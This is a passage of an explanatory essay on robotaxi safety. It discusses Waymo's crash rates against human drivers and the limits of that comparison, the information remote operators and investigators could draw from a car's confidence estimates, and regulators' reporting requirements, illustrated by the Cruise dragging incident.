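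At the March hearing, Waymo apologised and said it had adjusted its driving system, trained its emergency hotline staff further and begun to rank problems by urgency. But it declined to tell the supervisors how many remote operators it has relative to the size of its fleet, or when it would have more capacity.

### What Waymo's crash record measures

We need crash rates, not just three bad days, to judge how well robotaxis cope overall, and the best independent rates so far are encouraging. Waymo's driverless cars were in 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in the same four cities, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), which is based on *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026).

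The researchers first had to make the two sets of crashes comparable. During the study period, robotaxi companies had to report even minor crashes to the federal government, while about half of all crashes by human drivers are never reported to the police. So the team read the description of each robotaxi crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. The answer was yes or maybe for only 22% of the 736 crashes. Of these, 64 involved Waymo cars without a human driver, which had travelled about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024.

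Waymo's cars had 64 crashes, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 per million for human drivers, according to Smart Cities Dive. At the human rate, they would have had about 203. Allowing for chance, the reduction is very likely between about 60% and 76%, assuming the crashes are independent events.

Waymo's rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. It was 4% higher in Austin, although Waymo had driven relatively little there. Injury crashes were 81% less frequent overall.

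The study's results call for some caution. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes that Waymo's cars often drive empty, so fewer people are there to be hurt, and that they didn't use freeways during the study. Avoiding freeways may not have favoured Waymo, since freeways tend to have fewer crashes per mile than city streets. Domonoske, in *Are robotaxis finally here?*, adds that the comparison includes very bad drivers, and that many safety experts would prefer to compare robotaxis with professional or well-behaved drivers. Fifty million miles is also too few to say much about deaths, because American drivers have only slightly more than one fatal crash per 100 million miles.

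The study measures the whole system, including the sensors, the planner, the remote staff and the choice of streets, rather than how the cars handle doubt. Robotaxis don't drive drunk or look at phones, so they could crash much less often than people do even if their confidence were poorly calibrated. A car with excellent calibration could still crash often because of weak brakes.

Teoh and colleagues found that other vehicles rear-ended Waymo's cars 40% less often than they rear-ended human drivers. If the cars often braked hard for no good reason when unsure, we would expect them to be rear-ended more often. Perhaps they brake gently or keep a safer distance, which gives the driver behind more warning. The result doesn't rule out needless braking, but it suggests that any such braking isn't causing many crashes.

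Crash statistics mostly leave out stalled cars. The power cut happened after the study period, but a Waymo waiting at a dark junction would not have counted as a crash anyway, even if it held up an ambulance. Domonoske saw a smaller case in Los Angeles, where the Waymo she had ordered stopped in a junction and blocked a construction crew's truck for about four minutes. A company could lower its crash rate by having its cars stop whenever they are unsure, but much of the resulting delay would fall on other road users.

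Jonathan Adkins, who leads an association of state road safety officials, argued that we should judge robotaxis by data from millions of miles and not by isolated incidents. He is right when it comes to deciding whether to ride in one, because a passenger has good reason to choose a Waymo over an average human driver, at least on the kinds of streets in the study. But engineers learned things from the isolated incidents that they couldn't have learned from a crash rate: that relabeling a person could erase the car's record of their path, that a fallback maneuver could drag someone along the road, and that a thousand cars requesting help at once could overwhelm the staff who assist them.

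Researchers would need a car's internal records to measure how well it handles uncertainty. They could find moments when its confidence was low and check how often it slowed down, requested help or had a near miss. They could also count the crashes that happened when its confidence was high, since acting on uncertainty can't prevent those.

### Who else could see the car's doubt

If passengers aren't the right people to receive a confidence figure, remote staff may be, because they can act on it. They need to know what the car is unsure about and how long it can safely wait, and a question like "Is this junction clear?" is probably more useful to them than a percentage.

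Remote staff also need to pass what they learn to the rest of the company. In the Cruise case, Koopman found that the remote assistance team seemed to know about the dragging almost immediately, while the company's crisis team had to work it out early the next morning. During a power cut, managers would benefit from seeing that hundreds of cars are registering the same uncertainty, even if it is small in each car.

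Investigators can use the car's confidence figures after a crash. The NTSB could follow the Uber car's changing labels to a tenth of a second because Uber recorded the data and handed it over. If the record had also included the probability of each label, the investigators could have tested whether the software was unsure or confidently wrong. The EU's rules on recording events in fully automated cars don't require these probabilities to be recorded.

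Since 2021, a federal order in the US has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving, but not how many miles their cars travel or whether a human was driving. Waymo publishes its driverless mileage voluntarily, but the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) couldn't calculate crash rates for the other companies. IIHS wants a better national reporting system, partly because people won't be able to read every crash description as fleets grow.

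The rules for testing were looser still when the Uber car crashed. Companies could choose whether to send the government a safety self-assessment, and no one had to approve it. The NTSB later recommended that NHTSA, the national road safety regulator, require companies testing automated cars to submit one, and NHTSA (2020) replied to that recommendation. Even a compulsory self-assessment would mostly describe a company's intentions. It wouldn't show whether events the software gave a 5% chance happened about 5% of the time on the road.

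Regulators also depend on the company to tell them what matters. The day after its crash, Cruise held video meetings with several government agencies. Its staff planned to play a 45-second video that showed the car dragging a pedestrian and let it "speak for itself". In three of the meetings, a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the video clearly, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging. More than 100 Cruise employees already knew about it. These findings come from a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator. Three weeks after the crash, the state suspended Cruise's permit to run driverless cars.

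Quinn Emanuel found no proof that Cruise meant to deceive anyone. The law professor Bryant Walker Smith (2024) pointed out that the firm's clients were Cruise and General Motors. The firm also didn't interview the regulators. Even by the firm's account, officials could easily have missed the most important fact about the crash. A compulsory form with the question "Did the vehicle move after the collision?" would have been harder to get wrong than a video call.

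A similar form could cover how cars handle uncertainty. Each company might report how well calibrated its pedestrian predictions are in daylight, darkness, rain and fog. It could also report how often its cars request remote help, how long they usually wait for it, how long the slowest 1% of requests take, and how often a car blocks a road for more than five minutes. San Francisco's supervisors asked for some of this information but couldn't get it.

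If regulators judged companies by how often their cars ask for help, the companies would have an incentive to make the cars ask less often, even when asking is wise. Regulators would therefore need to see what happened after each request and what happened when a car didn't ask. They would also have to define terms like "confidence", which two companies could use to mean quite different things.

Some people think passengers have a right to know how sure the car is. Reporting to a regulator would meet part of that demand better than a screen could. A passenger who sees "95%" can't test it, but a regulator with records from a million trips can check whether the software is right 95% of the time when it is 95% confident. Passengers benefit only if the regulator publishes the results in a form that helps them decide whether to ride on a foggy night. If the reports stay secret, passengers have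 to trust the regulator as well as the company. A passenger also couldn't learn from an annual table that her own car has had a dirty sensor for the last ten minutes.
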